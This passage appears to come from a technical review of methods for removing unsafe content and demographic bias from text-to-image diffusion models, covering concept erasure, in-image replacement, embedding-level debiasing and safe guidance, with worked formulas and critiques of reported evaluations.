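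Yesiltepe and colleagues directly measured how much each method changed occupations it was not supposed to touch. MIST altered the pixels least in most cases, and for CEOs the shift was 55 units, compared with 100 for UCE. MIST was mainly intended for combined attributes, and it produced nearly even shares of these in most tests, each with 500 images. However, CLIP again assigned the labels, and Yesiltepe and colleagues advise caution about every result involving race. Their six racial categories depend on the kind of automatic label that Gandikota and colleagues had considered too unreliable to count.

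## Can a harmful element be found and replaced inside the picture?

TIME and UCE change how a model responds to a word. But an unwanted element can appear in a picture even when the prompt doesn't name it. The prompt may describe it indirectly, or it may already be in a picture that a user uploads for editing, which many services now allow. Some researchers have therefore tried to find and replace the element in the picture itself.

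*Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* (Das, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues for finding and replacing harmful elements inside the picture. It reports tests of three techniques that change a model's weights (UCE and the newer Moderator and MACE) and concludes that none erases the concepts it targets.

### How Moderator and MACE remove a concept

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Moderator*, let an administrator write a policy that names an object, an action or a style, together with its context. A policy can ban pictures of Tom Hanks advertising McDonald's, for example, and still allow other pictures of him. The system asks the model for the banned pictures and fine-tunes a copy of the model on them, so that the copy draws them more readily. It then moves the original weights $\theta$ the opposite way:

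$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - s\,(\theta_{\text{copy}} - \theta),$$

where $s$ sets the strength. In a trial with 32 Stable Diffusion users, 65% failed to produce the banned content within 15 attempts.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *MACE* to erase up to 100 concepts at once. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the other words in a prompt carry traces of the target. MACE first removes these traces with a least-squares formula like UCE's, which makes the other words behave as if a general term, such as "sky", had replaced "airplane". For each target, MACE then generates eight pictures, marks the region that shows the target, and trains a small add-on to $W_K$ and $W_V$ that lowers the target word's attention weights in that region. A second closed-form calculation merges the add-ons.

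MACE achieved strong results in tests that all began with a prompt. After it erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector recognised them in 4.3% of images, down from 96.5%. Recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 93.9% to 84.6%. On the 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues used to test UCE, MACE reduced the number of exposed body parts from 743 to 111, while UCE reduced it to 182.

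### Rebuilding a picture with an edited model

Das and colleagues instead tested with images, reasoning that a model that had really lost a concept could not produce it even when given an image of it. They used SDXL to generate 50 images for each of nine concepts: nudity, Grumpy Cat, R2D2 and six celebrities. They then applied each technique to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and had the edited models reconstruct the images with an empty prompt.

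The edits barely affected reconstruction. For nudity, Grumpy Cat and R2D2, the LPIPS distance between the original and the reconstruction was 0.01 to 0.03, the same as for the unedited model. Most celebrity reconstructions were closer to the originals than the unedited model's. A celebrity detector recognised 86% to 100% of the faces, compared with 84% to 94% without edits.

Whether this shows that the concepts were still in the weights depends on how the reconstruction works. Das and colleagues used a method from Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023), in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*. If $\mu_t(x_t)$ stands for the part of the update rule that depends on the network and $z_t$ for the fresh noise, a denoising step is

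$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t(x_t) + \sigma_t z_t .$$

To reconstruct a given image, the method makes a series of noisy copies of it, $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and works out which noise would lead from each copy to the next cleaner one:

$$z_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - \mu_t(x_t)}{\sigma_t}.$$

It stores these values and then runs the generator with them in place of random noise. Substituting the second formula into the first gives

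$$\mu_t(x_t) + \sigma_t\,\frac{x_{t-1} - \mu_t(x_t)}{\sigma_t} = x_{t-1}.$$

The network's contribution cancels out. If the next value at some position should be 5 and $\sigma_t = 1$, the method stores 1 when the network's part is 4, and 25 when a badly damaged network produces −20. The result is 5 in both cases. The stored noise therefore rebuilds the image "up to machine precision", as Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues put it, whatever the network has learned.

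This is true as long as the same network both calculates and uses the stored noise. Das and colleagues edited each model before running the whole procedure, so the condition seems to hold. Their reconstructions were not perfect, perhaps because the compression into latents lost some detail. But three very different edits gave almost the same pixel error for Brad Pitt (69.39, 69.33 and 69.33), as one would expect if the edited weights hardly mattered. The unedited model's error was higher, at 100.19, and they left it to future work to explain why some edits improved reconstruction.

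The empty prompt weakens the test further because UCE and MACE change how cross-attention treats particular words, and an empty prompt contains none of them. Das and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the failure. The experiment also lacked a useful control, which would have been a photograph of someone who appears nowhere in the training data. An unedited model could almost certainly rebuild that photograph too, which would not show that it had learned the person's face.

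So the experiment doesn't show whether the three techniques erase anything. Two other papers give better grounds for doubting that they do. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) and *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) both found that supposedly erased concepts can often be recovered.

The result matters for image editing services, because a company that removes a concept from a model's weights cannot expect the removal to act on images that users upload. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar weakness in commercial services in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*. They paired 660 images, half of them unsafe, with nine editing instructions each. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image blocked 87.1% of harmful instructions and GPT Image 1 Mini blocked 81.6%. When the image was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such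 as a request to improve the quality, the two models blocked only 24.2% and 22.4% of requests. They also blocked about a fifth of requests to obscure or anonymise something in an unsafe image, although those edits would have made it safer.

### Keeping the rest of the picture

Das and colleagues object to refusing to deliver unsafe pictures, because a service often can't tell a malicious user from someone who got an unacceptable result by accident and still wants a usable picture. They therefore ask for both effectiveness and fidelity, meaning that a correction should replace the unacceptable element and preserve everything else. *SafeEditor* (2025), which describes another method for editing finished images, adds that judging the prompt leads to unnecessary refusals, because a prompt that looks unsafe may still produce a safe picture.

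The simplest way to replace something in a finished picture is to redraw all of it. *SDEdit* (2021) adds enough noise to an image to partly obscure it, then denoises it. Denoising with a new prompt such as "random man" can turn a picture of Joe Biden into a picture of someone else. If too little noise is added, the result stays close to the input but may look unrealistic, while too much noise gives a realistic picture that has little in common with the input.

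In tests by Das and colleagues, SDEdit removed the celebrities almost completely but damaged the rest of the picture. It changed Biden's background, hair and tie, put a hat on Brad Pitt, and turned Taylor Swift and Angelina Jolie into cartoon-like sketches. Longer prompts that listed what to keep reduced the damage, but each picture would need its own. The obvious remedy is to confine the change to part of the image.

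### Replacing a region while the picture forms

*Concept Replacer* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) replaces a concept during generation. A localizer finds the concept in the partly formed picture, and an altered cross-attention layer draws something else there.

The localizer is a copy of the U-Net, fine-tuned on as few as one or ten images in which someone has outlined the concept. It builds its mask from the attention weights. The U-Net computes the cross-attention for the concept's word at several resolutions. The coarse maps are better at telling concepts apart, while the fine ones contain more detail. With $L$ as the average of the coarse maps and $H$ as the average of the fine ones, the localizer computes

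$$C = L + L \odot H,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying position by position. A position with 0.9 in the coarse map and 0.8 in the fine one gets 1.62. With 0.1 in the coarse map and the same 0.8 in the fine one, it gets only 0.18. Fine detail therefore counts only where the coarse map has already found the concept.

Self-attention then extends the mask to more of the object, because parts of the same object tend to attend to one another. If $C$ is flattened into a row vector and $A_{\text{self}}$ is the averaged self-attention matrix, the extended mask is $S = C A_{\text{self}}$. The multiplication spreads high values to related positions, so a mask that first covered part of a shirt can grow to cover all of it.

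The replacement itself needs no training. Suppose the user's prompt produces a naked person and the operator's replacement prompt describes clothes. Each cross-attention layer processes both prompts and combines the results:

$$O = S \odot \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_r^{\top}}{\sqrt m}\right)V_r + (1-S)\odot \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_p^{\top}}{\sqrt m}\right)V_p .$$

The keys and values marked $r$ come from the replacement prompt, and those marked $p$ come from the user's prompt. The layer follows the replacement prompt where $S$ is 1 and the user's prompt where $S$ is 0. Other layers still mix information between positions, which helps the new content blend in but can also change the surroundings slightly.

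Zhang and colleagues tested the localizer on photographs of faces and cars. They scored each part by intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover.

| Training images | Faces: Concept Replacer | Faces: SLiMe | Cars: Concept Replacer | Cars: SLiMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.1% | 75.7% | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 70.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 61.6% |

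The averages hide some weak results. With one training image, Concept Replacer scored just 38.9% on clothing, compared with 52.6% for SLiMe, an earlier method that also learns from a few examples. The test was also easier than the real task, because the localizer worked on photographs with very little added noise (steps 5, 50 and 100, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise). During generation it works at steps 666, 726 and 766, when the picture is much less distinct. The scores show that the localizer can learn from a few examples, but they don't show how accurately it finds nudity in a half-formed image.

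Zhang and colleagues tested the replacement by generating images from prompts likely to produce nudity and using a detector to count instances of it. In every category the detector distinguishes, Concept Replacer reduced nudity more than ESD, Safe Latent Diffusion (which corrects the noise prediction) and Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered its training images.

On ordinary captions, FID rose from 14.50 to 15.15 and CLIP score fell from 31.32 to 30.67. These changes are small, but with the same random starts, a perfect localizer would have caused none, because the original model runs as usual when the localizer finds nothing. The localizer may sometimes have reacted to harmless pictures.

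The timing of the replacement also matters. Zhang and colleagues replaced Brad Pitt with Leonardo DiCaprio at different points in the generation process, which counts down from step 1,000. Replacements made before the count reached 900 changed the whole composition, while later ones preserved it. They chose step 666, about a third of the way through, as a compromise.

### Replacing a region in the finished picture

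Concept Replacer needs access to the inside of the generator, which a company that uses someone else's model may not have. Editing the finished picture avoids this problem. AntiMirror, the method that Das and colleagues proposed, does so for celebrity faces:

1. A face detector cuts out the face, and a second detector checks whether it belongs to a listed celebrity.
2. If it does, a segmentation network outlines the eyes, nose, lips and chin.
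3. The program enlarges or shifts these outlines, and a trained network redraws the face to fit them.
4. A blending step puts the new face back into the original picture.

AntiMirror doesn't need a prompt, and it leaves the background alone. The table gives the range across the six celebrities.

| Method | Faces still recognised | LPIPS distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 97–100% | 0.03–0.06 |
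| SDEdit | 0–2% | 0.37–0.61 |
| AntiMirror | 0–23% | 0.28–0.40 |

AntiMirror changed every celebrity's picture less than SDEdit did. The detector still identified Angelina Jolie in 23% of AntiMirror's images of her, but each of the other five celebrities in 5% or less. However, CLIP rated AntiMirror's pictures about as close to the celebrities' names as the unedited ones. Das and colleagues attribute this to CLIP also responding to features such as a person's usual clothes, which AntiMirror keeps on purpose. That is plausible, but people may recognise a politician by the same features, and a detector that uses only faces would miss this.

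*REVISION* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to nudity, copyrighted characters, public figures, smoking and alcohol, and violence and weapons. Its system, ReVision, gives the finished picture to a vision-language model (a language model that can also process images), along with a written policy that can be extended with a new rule just by adding a sentence. For each violation, the model returns a description of the problem, a safe substitute and a box around the affected area. An existing editor, LOCATEdit, then makes the change.

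LOCATEdit builds its mask from attention weights, much as Concept Replacer does, and the mask can spread too far. If a naked woman stands next to a clothed man, the mask can cover him too, and the editor changes both. ReVision therefore keeps only the part of the mask that lies inside the box. In pictures with several people or objects, this reduced the LPIPS distance outside the boxes from 0.166 to 0.058. This measure favours ReVision because the box is meant to block edits in that area. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also misses any damage to harmless content inside the box.

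A study with people gives more independent evidence that the edits work. Singh and colleagues showed 35 students 18 original and 18 edited pictures and asked whether they contained anything from the five categories. The students recognised the unacceptable content in about 96% of judgments of the originals and 15% of judgments of the edited pictures. Excluding vague answers such as "superhero" lowers the second figure to 10%. On AntiMirror's own test images, ReVision reduced recognition of Jolie from 23% to 0% and changed her pictures less than AntiMirror did (an LPIPS distance of 0.22 versus 0.37).

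ReVision can only correct what its detector finds, so an unsafe picture that the detector misses reaches the user unchanged. Gemini 3.5 Flash, used as the detector, found the intended category in 88.4% of 800 test images, but in only 60.4% of those meant to show smoking or alcohol and 59.3% of those meant to show nudity. The true rates are probably higher, because the labels came from the prompts, and some pictures labelled as nude showed a clothed person. The reported result that no nudity remained in any edited picture doesn't cover pictures the detector missed.

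When used as the detector, GPT-4o returned refusals for 41 images, 40 of which were meant to show public figures. Smoking was also hard to correct, or at least the correction was hard to measure. After editing, the smoking pictures still had higher CLIP similarity to the unsafe description than to the safe one. Singh and colleagues think this is because a cigarette covers so few pixels that removing it barely changes the CLIP score.

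The process takes time as well. Gemini typically needed 7.2 seconds per picture, and each replacement added one or two more.

### Why a mask does not suit a skewed distribution

UCE is the only one of the six methods below whose developers tested it on social bias.

| Method | What its developers tested it on | Demographic skew tested? |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | Professions, artists, objects, nudity | Yes |
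| Moderator | Written policies, prompts for inappropriate content | No |
| MACE | Objects, celebrities, explicit content, artistic styles | No |
| Concept Replacer | Nudity, with examples of other replacements | No |
| AntiMirror | Celebrity likenesses | No |
| ReVision | Nudity, characters, public figures, smoking and alcohol, violence and weapons | No |

Wang and colleagues list discrimination and bias among 24 reasons for moderating a generator, and give removing or replacing an object as the usual remedy. That may work for a racist caricature, which is offensive in a single picture, but not for a model that draws 96 of every 100 chief executives as men. None of those pictures contains anything wrong on its own, so a detector that checks one picture at a time can't find the bias.

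An operator could add a rule for choosing which pictures to change. To go from 4 women in 100 pictures to 50, the rule would have to select 46 of the 96 pictures of men at random, or about 48%. This percentage would differ between professions and models, and the rule would have to exclude prompts such as "a male CEO". The mask would be used only to change the pictures the rule had selected.

Masked replacement would also be poorly suited to changing a person's apparent gender. Unlike a weapon, which has an outline, apparent gender depends on the face, hair, body and clothes together, so the mask would have to cover most of the person and would protect little except the background. Timing could also be a problem. Concept Replacer starts late to preserve the composition, but Chakraborty and colleagues found that the early steps tend to determine a person's gender. Starting earlier would be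 difficult because there is hardly a figure to mask at that stage.

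## Can bias be taken out of the encoded prompt?

A mask can work only after a figure has begun to form. The text embedding exists before the first denoising step, when none of the person's features are settled, so correcting it can still influence who appears. Most such corrections leave the model's weights unchanged and require only an addition or a matrix multiplication per prompt.

Removing gender from the embedding does little to balance the genders in the images. The more successful methods add a randomly chosen gender.

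### Removing a gender direction

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) borrows a technique that researchers had used to remove gender from word embeddings. The simplest version starts with two prompts that differ only in gender, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Subtracting the first prompt's vector from the second's cancels what they share and leaves a vector $g$ that points from male to female.

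The next step is to subtract a multiple of $g$ from an embedding $z$ so that nothing remains along $g$. If the multiple is $k$, the remainder must be at right angles to $g$, so $g\cdot(z-kg)=0$ and $k = (g\cdot z)/(g\cdot g)$. The corrected embedding is

$$z' = z - \frac{g\cdot z}{g\cdot g}\,g .$$

This operation is an orthogonal projection. Multiplying $z$ by $P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$ removes several directions at once, where the columns of the matrix $A$ are those directions.

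Suppose the encoder turns "male doctor" into $(5,0)$, "female doctor" into $(3,4)$ and plain "doctor" into $(4.5,1)$, a quarter of the way from male to female. Then $g=(-2,4)$, $g\cdot g=20$ and $g\cdot z=-5$, so $k=-0.25$ and

$$z' = (4.5,1) + 0.25\,(-2,4) = (4,2).$$

The corrected vector is exactly halfway between the two gendered prompts because their vectors have the same length. In general, the projection guarantees equal dot products with the two vectors, but not equal distances from them. It also sends both "male doctor" and "female doctor" to $(4,2)$, so a user's request for a female doctor would no longer specify gender.

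### The calibrated version, Debias-VL

A few prompts give only a rough estimate of the gender direction. Chuang and colleagues therefore collect $n$ pairs of prompts, each naming one profession in a male and a female version. Subtracting within each pair gives $n$ estimates of the direction, $g_1,\dots,g_n$. They then look for a matrix $P$ that shrinks all of these differences without straying far from $P_0$:

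$$\min_P\; \|P-P_0\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\|Pg_s\|^2 .$$

Like the loss in TIME, this one is quadratic and has a closed-form solution:

$$P^* = P_0\Big(I + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} g_s g_s^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

For image generation they replace $P_0$ with the identity matrix, because the aim is to balance gender, not erase it. With a single pair, the formula shrinks the component along $g$ by the factor $1/(1+\lambda\, g\cdot g)$ and leaves the rest of the embedding unchanged. In the example, $\lambda=0.05$ halves that component and moves "doctor" to $(4.25,1.5)$. Larger values of $\lambda$ shrink the component further toward zero.

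Chuang and colleagues computed the matrix from 80 professions and tested it on 20 others, generating 100 images per profession with Stable Diffusion 2.1. For the new professions, the average distance between the male and female versions of a prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.16. Gender imbalance in the images fell much less. Converted to the Δ scale, it went from 0.58 to 0.50 when CLIP assigned the labels, and from 0.67 to 0.53 when people did. Later papers call this method Debias-VL and often use it as a baseline. UCE scored better than Debias-VL in the UCE paper's comparison.

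### Why a neutral embedding can give skewed images

When a generator draws one doctor from the halfway embedding $(4,2)$, the picture still shows either a man or a woman. Which one it shows depends on the random noise and on how the noise-prediction network responds to that vector. If the network was trained mostly on pictures of male doctors, the embedding that produces women half the time might be $(3.4,3.2)$, four-fifths of the way to "female doctor". The halfway embedding would then still produce mostly men.

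Fair Mapping is a more direct test of neutrality. In *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*, Li, Hu and colleagues trained a linear map between the text encoder and the rest of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It turns the plain prompt's embedding into $v$ and the gendered or racial versions into $v_1, v_2, \dots$. The training loss penalises changes to the original embeddings and adds the standard deviation of the distances $\|v-v_j\|$, which is zero when the plain prompt is equally far from every group. A separate detector lets prompts that already name a group skip the map, so that "a female doctor" keeps its meaning.

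Across 150 occupations, Δ for gender fell from 0.89 to 0.73. UCE reached 0.76, and Debias-VL scored 0.91, slightly worse than no correction. The CLIP score dropped from 0.232 to 0.202, and human raters also judged the images a worse match for their prompts, though more realistic. The results for race are hard to interpret because the unedited model's score of 0.465 exceeds 0.433, the maximum the paper's formula allows for four groups.

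Removal may also be less complete than it looks. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) cites a finding that gender bias survives in the distances between "neutralised" words, and therefore avoids correcting embeddings. After a projection, the vectors for stereotypically female jobs could still lie close together, and a network could respond to that pattern.

A generator can produce an even gender split without a neutral embedding. Pushing half the prompts towards "female" and half towards "male" makes the network's own default matter much less, as long as each push is strong enough to overcome it.

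### FairImagen: removing a direction and adding it back

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) combines removal with a random push. It uses Stable Diffusion 3, which receives both the vectors for individual tokens and a pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole prompt.

FairImagen begins with a small set of prompts labelled by group, such as "a lady playing computer". Ordinary principal component analysis would find the $d$ directions along which the embeddings of these prompts vary most. The fair version also penalises directions that separate the groups:

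$$\min_{P^\top P = I}\; -\mathrm{Tr}(P^\top \Sigma P) + \lambda\,\|BP\|_F^2 .$$

The columns of $P$ are the directions to keep, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and each row of $B$ represents one group's average embedding. The first term favors directions along which the embeddings vary a lot, and the second penalizes directions that reveal the group. At generation time the method replaces each embedding $E$ with $PP^\top E$, which discards everything outside the retained space.

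Fu and colleagues varied the size of that space from 200 to 2,000 dimensions and found that smaller spaces generally gave fairer results but poorer image quality and a weaker match to the prompt. The penalty can remove only traces of gender that lie along straight lines. A smaller space probably removes some of the remaining traces too, along with part of the prompt's meaning.

The second stage puts group information back. Let $\nu_g$ be the average embedding of group $g$ minus the average over all groups. FairImagen measures how far each training prompt from that group extends along $\nu_g$, draws one of these values, $\delta$, at random, and changes the projected pooled embedding $E'$ to

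$$E'' = E' + \epsilon\,\delta\,\nu_g ,$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the overall strength. Fu and colleagues call this noise, but it points in a meaningful direction. Without it, a male firefighter came out clean-shaven and rather neutral, and with it he had a beard.

A comparison of different kinds of noise suggests that the second stage accounts for most of the improvement in fairness. The fairness score runs from 0, when only one group appears, to 1, when all groups appear equally often, and for gender it equals $1-\Delta$. The original embedding scored 0.136, projection with noise in random directions scored 0.167, and projection with noise along the group directions scored 0.455. In a separate test on firefighters, the images still skewed male when the noise was zero, and balancing them required a push towards "female". Fu and colleagues attribute this skew to a male majority in the prompts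 used to build the projection.

The main test covered 100 professions with 12 images each, and an automatic classifier labelled the faces. The last column shows FairPrompt, a comparison method that writes the group directly into the prompt for each image.

| Correction for | Score for | Unedited | FairImagen | FairPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Gender | 0.167 | 0.560 | 0.732 |
| Race | Race | 0.193 | 0.389 | 0.444 |
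| Both | Gender | 0.163 | 0.537 | 0.690 |
| Both | Race | 0.193 | 0.320 | 0.478 |

With only twelve images per prompt, a generator that chose gender by tossing a fair coin would score about 0.77, if the score is an average over prompts, as the set-up suggests. FairImagen's lead for gender over the next-best automatic method is also small. That method, which swaps gendered words to build its training data, scored 0.547, and the gap is about half the standard deviation between random seeds. When FairImagen corrected for gender, match to the prompt fell slightly, from 0.785 to 0.771, and so did a measure of visual quality, from 0.574 to 0.541.

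To correct gender and race together, FairImagen treats each combination, such as "Black female", as its own group and computes one projection. In a separate comparison, this raised the gender score to 0.429. Removing gender and race one after the other gave only 0.106, probably because each projection discards more of the embedding. The race scores were similar (0.325 and 0.345).

FairPrompt did best in every row of the table. Fu and colleagues consider it an upper bound because someone has to tailor the prompts by hand, but software could insert a word such as "female" into half of them. FairImagen has a stronger case on prompts like "a middle ages blacksmith" or "the Pope", where FairPrompt added women and FairImagen still produced mostly men. But a strong association in an embedding can reflect a stereotype as easily as a historical fact, and the projection cannot distinguish the two.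 Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly occupations, with two genders and coarse racial categories, and that the best settings vary by task.

### Embedding Arithmetic: adding without removing

Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, dropped the projection and kept only the push. Their steering direction for an attribute $A$ is the average change in the embedding when that attribute enters a prompt:

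$$v_A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\mathcal{E}(T_k \oplus A) - \mathcal{E}(T_k)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the text encoder, $T_k$ is a prompt for the $k$-th profession, and $T_k\oplus A$ is the same prompt with a word such as "female" added. Sambandham and Schön averaged over ten professions and stored 14 vectors: two for gender, four for race and eight for combinations of the two. For each image, the method picks a vector according to the desired proportions and adds it to the embedding of the user's prompt:

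$$e_{\text{target}} = e_{\text{base}} + \alpha\, v_A .$$

Averaging over several professions matters because a vector derived from just one can fail. A gender vector from "mechanic" alone left 96% of carpenters male, and one from "childcare worker" alone left 85% of flight attendants female.

Sambandham and Schön tested the method on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. FLUX has two text encoders, CLIP and a language model called T5. They changed only CLIP's pooled embedding because they reasoned that it carries the overall character of the image. They generated 100 portraits for each of four professions that were not used to build the vectors, always with $\alpha=1.25$. The table gives gender entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone has the same gender.

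| Model and correction | Firefighter | Mechanic | Flight attendant | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, unedited | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| FLUX, Debias-VL | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| FLUX, gender vectors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| FLUX, combined vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| SD 3.5, unedited | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SD 3.5, Debias-VL | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
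| SD 3.5, gender vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| SD 3.5, combined vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Entropy makes moderate skews look small, since a 75/25 split still scores 0.81. The score of 0.39 for flight attendants corresponds to a split of about 92/8. The fixed strength is a likely reason for such failures. When Sambandham and Schön varied the strength $\alpha$ on FLUX, carpenters switched to female at about 0.75, but nurses switched to male only at about 1.5, above the 1.25 used in the main test. The combined vectors also raised racial entropy from a range of 0.08–0.47 to 0.79–0.98.

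They introduced the Concept Coherence Score to check that a steered nurse still looked like a nurse. Three models that answer questions about images are asked "Is the person in this image a nurse?", and the score is the average probability they give to "yes". This avoids using CLIP to judge images that a CLIP embedding helped to produce. With the combined vectors, the score usually stayed within 0.04 of the unedited model's, though for mechanics in Stable Diffusion 3.5 it fell from 0.69 to 0.61. That drop is larger than it looks because the scale is compressed. In a check with carpenters, suitable images had median scores above 0.45 and unrelated ones scored below 0.25. Coherence declined sharply at strengths above 3.

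The vectors are also considerably entangled. Those for "male" and "female" are positively correlated, not opposite, and Sambandham and Schön suggest that both contain a shared component, such as "human subject". The vectors for different races are correlated too. Simple addition still works well enough for steering. Adding the vectors for "black" and "female" comes close to the vector for "black female", and the cosine similarity for combinations of this kind was above 0.87. For most groups, the summed vector and the single vector for the combination produced the requested people at rates within 3 percentage points of each other. Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for separable attributes in text features.

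Because the method shifts a single vector for the whole prompt, "a team of doctors" may become all women or all men instead of a mixed group. The method also cannot assign different genders to two people in the same scene.

### Changing the vector of a single word

Adding one vector to a whole prompt affects everything in it. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) introduces EmbEdit, which instead edits the table where the text encoder looks up a starting vector for each token. EmbEdit adjusts only the entry for a word such as "CEO" until the encoder's output for "a CEO" is close to its output for "a female CEO". This changes 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Prompts that don't contain the word produce exactly the same images as before, which neither TIME nor UCE can guarantee.

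On TIME's test of 104 assumptions, EmbEdit produced the new attribute in 93.2% of images for the edited prompt, against 87.2% for TIME. It also affected nearby prompts less (77.1% kept the old attribute, against 66.5% with TIME). When He and colleagues made 77 edits in one model, EmbEdit still worked, while applying TIME repeatedly left the model producing only noise.

He and colleagues edited six professions for gender and generated 144 images of each. Average Δ fell from 0.60 to 0.12, compared with 0.31 for TIME. The share of women rose from 6% to 40% among CEOs and fell from 97% to 44% among housekeepers. However, they set the strength of the edits by hand, with stronger edits for more biased professions. They also tried an automatic version that made "CEO" equally distant from "male CEO" and "female CEO", but it did no better than the manual settings. Like Fair Mapping, this version relies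 on a halfway embedding.

Editing a name made of several words can also change what each word means in other prompts. Editing "ice cream" to mean strawberry ice cream changed the entries for both "ice" and "cream", and a bucket of ice then turned red.

### Extending the idea to nudity and violence

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, used an added vector against harmful content as well as bias. They first tried subtracting the embedding of "a person" from that of "a person wearing clothes", but the resulting direction also changed unrelated parts of the picture. They therefore learned the direction $d$ from the generator itself:

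$$d^* = \arg\min_d \sum_{c,t}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c+d) - \psi_t\big\|^2 .$$

The target $\psi_t$ is the noise prediction that guidance would give if it pushed the image away from a concept such as nudity or, for fairness, towards an attribute such as "female". Training finds a fixed change to the text embedding, $d$, that has nearly the same effect. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $d$ has the same shape as the embedding, 77 tokens by 768 coordinates. Li, Chen and colleagues built it from 845 numbers because letting every entry vary freely distorted the images.

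The method adds the same vector to every prompt, harmless or not, and uses no boundary, despite the name "safe region". On 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate images, the share flagged by either of two detectors fell from 40% to 12%, compared with 18% for ESD. The share fell from 37% to 8% for sexual prompts and from 42% to 15% for violent ones. The method also resisted prompts designed to bypass safety measures better than competing methods did, although 31.6% of those aimed at nudity still succeeded. It did little harm to results on ordinary captions, where FID rose from 14.30 to 15.13 and CLIP score fell from 0.263 to 0.259.

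For fairness, one vector per group was learned from prompts such as "a person", and one of these vectors was chosen at random for each image. Across 36 professions, average Δ for gender fell from 0.68 to 0.19, and the equivalent measure for race fell from 0.55 to 0.13. UCE reached 0.26 for gender and 0.30 for race. The gap between the methods was wider for prompts such as "a photo of a successful doctor", where Δ for gender was 0.16 with the sampled vectors and 0.46 with UCE. A wider gap would be expected if UCE's edits depend on the wording used to tune them.

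With 50 denoising steps, adding the safety vector before step 10 changed the content of the pictures too much, and adding it after step 25 had little or no effect. Li, Chen and colleagues recommend step 15, but the best step varied from prompt to prompt.

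## How does guidance steer an image while it is being generated?

Li, Chen and colleagues trained their vector to imitate guidance, but guidance can also make the correction directly, without any training. It adjusts the noise prediction that the network makes at each step, so the correction can change as the image forms. This usually requires extra computation for every image.

Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference $\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)$ between the noise predictions for the prompt $c$ and for an empty prompt. Replacing $c$ with any other description $e$, such as "female person", gives a steering direction $\epsilon(e)-\epsilon(\varnothing)$ that the sampler can add or subtract.

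### Subtracting an unsafe concept

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, subtract a direction for unsafe content. Their unsafe description $u$ is a list of 20 items that includes hate, nudity, blood and theft, and an operator can change it by editing the text. The network makes a third prediction, $\epsilon(u)$, and the guidance formula becomes

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \lambda\,\big[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)-\gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu\odot\big[\epsilon(u)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big].$$

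The factor $\mu$ is meant to confine the correction to places where the prompt is leading towards the unsafe concept. For each number $i$ in the latent,

$$\mu_i=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\; s\,|\epsilon(c)_i-\epsilon(u)_i|\big) & \text{if } \epsilon(c)_i-\epsilon(u)_i<\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ sets the strength and $\tau$ is the threshold. (The published formula has "max" instead of "min", but the text around it describes a cap at 1.)

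Suppose $\lambda=7.5$, $s=1000$, $\tau=0.01$ and $\epsilon(\varnothing)_i=0$. If the prompt gives 0.20 and the unsafe description gives 0.30, the difference of −0.10 is below the threshold, so $\mu_i=1$. The guided value is then $7.5\times(0.20-0.30)=-0.75$, where ordinary guidance would give 1.5. If the unsafe description gives 0.05 instead, the difference is above the threshold and the value stays at 1.5. But the rule treats positive and negative numbers differently. If the prompt gives −0.20 and the unsafe description gives −0.30, the difference is +0.10, so the formula makes no correction, although the prompt leans towards the unsafe concept just as much as in the first case.

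The correction usually starts after several warm-up steps, so the layout forms first and the picture stays closer to the original.

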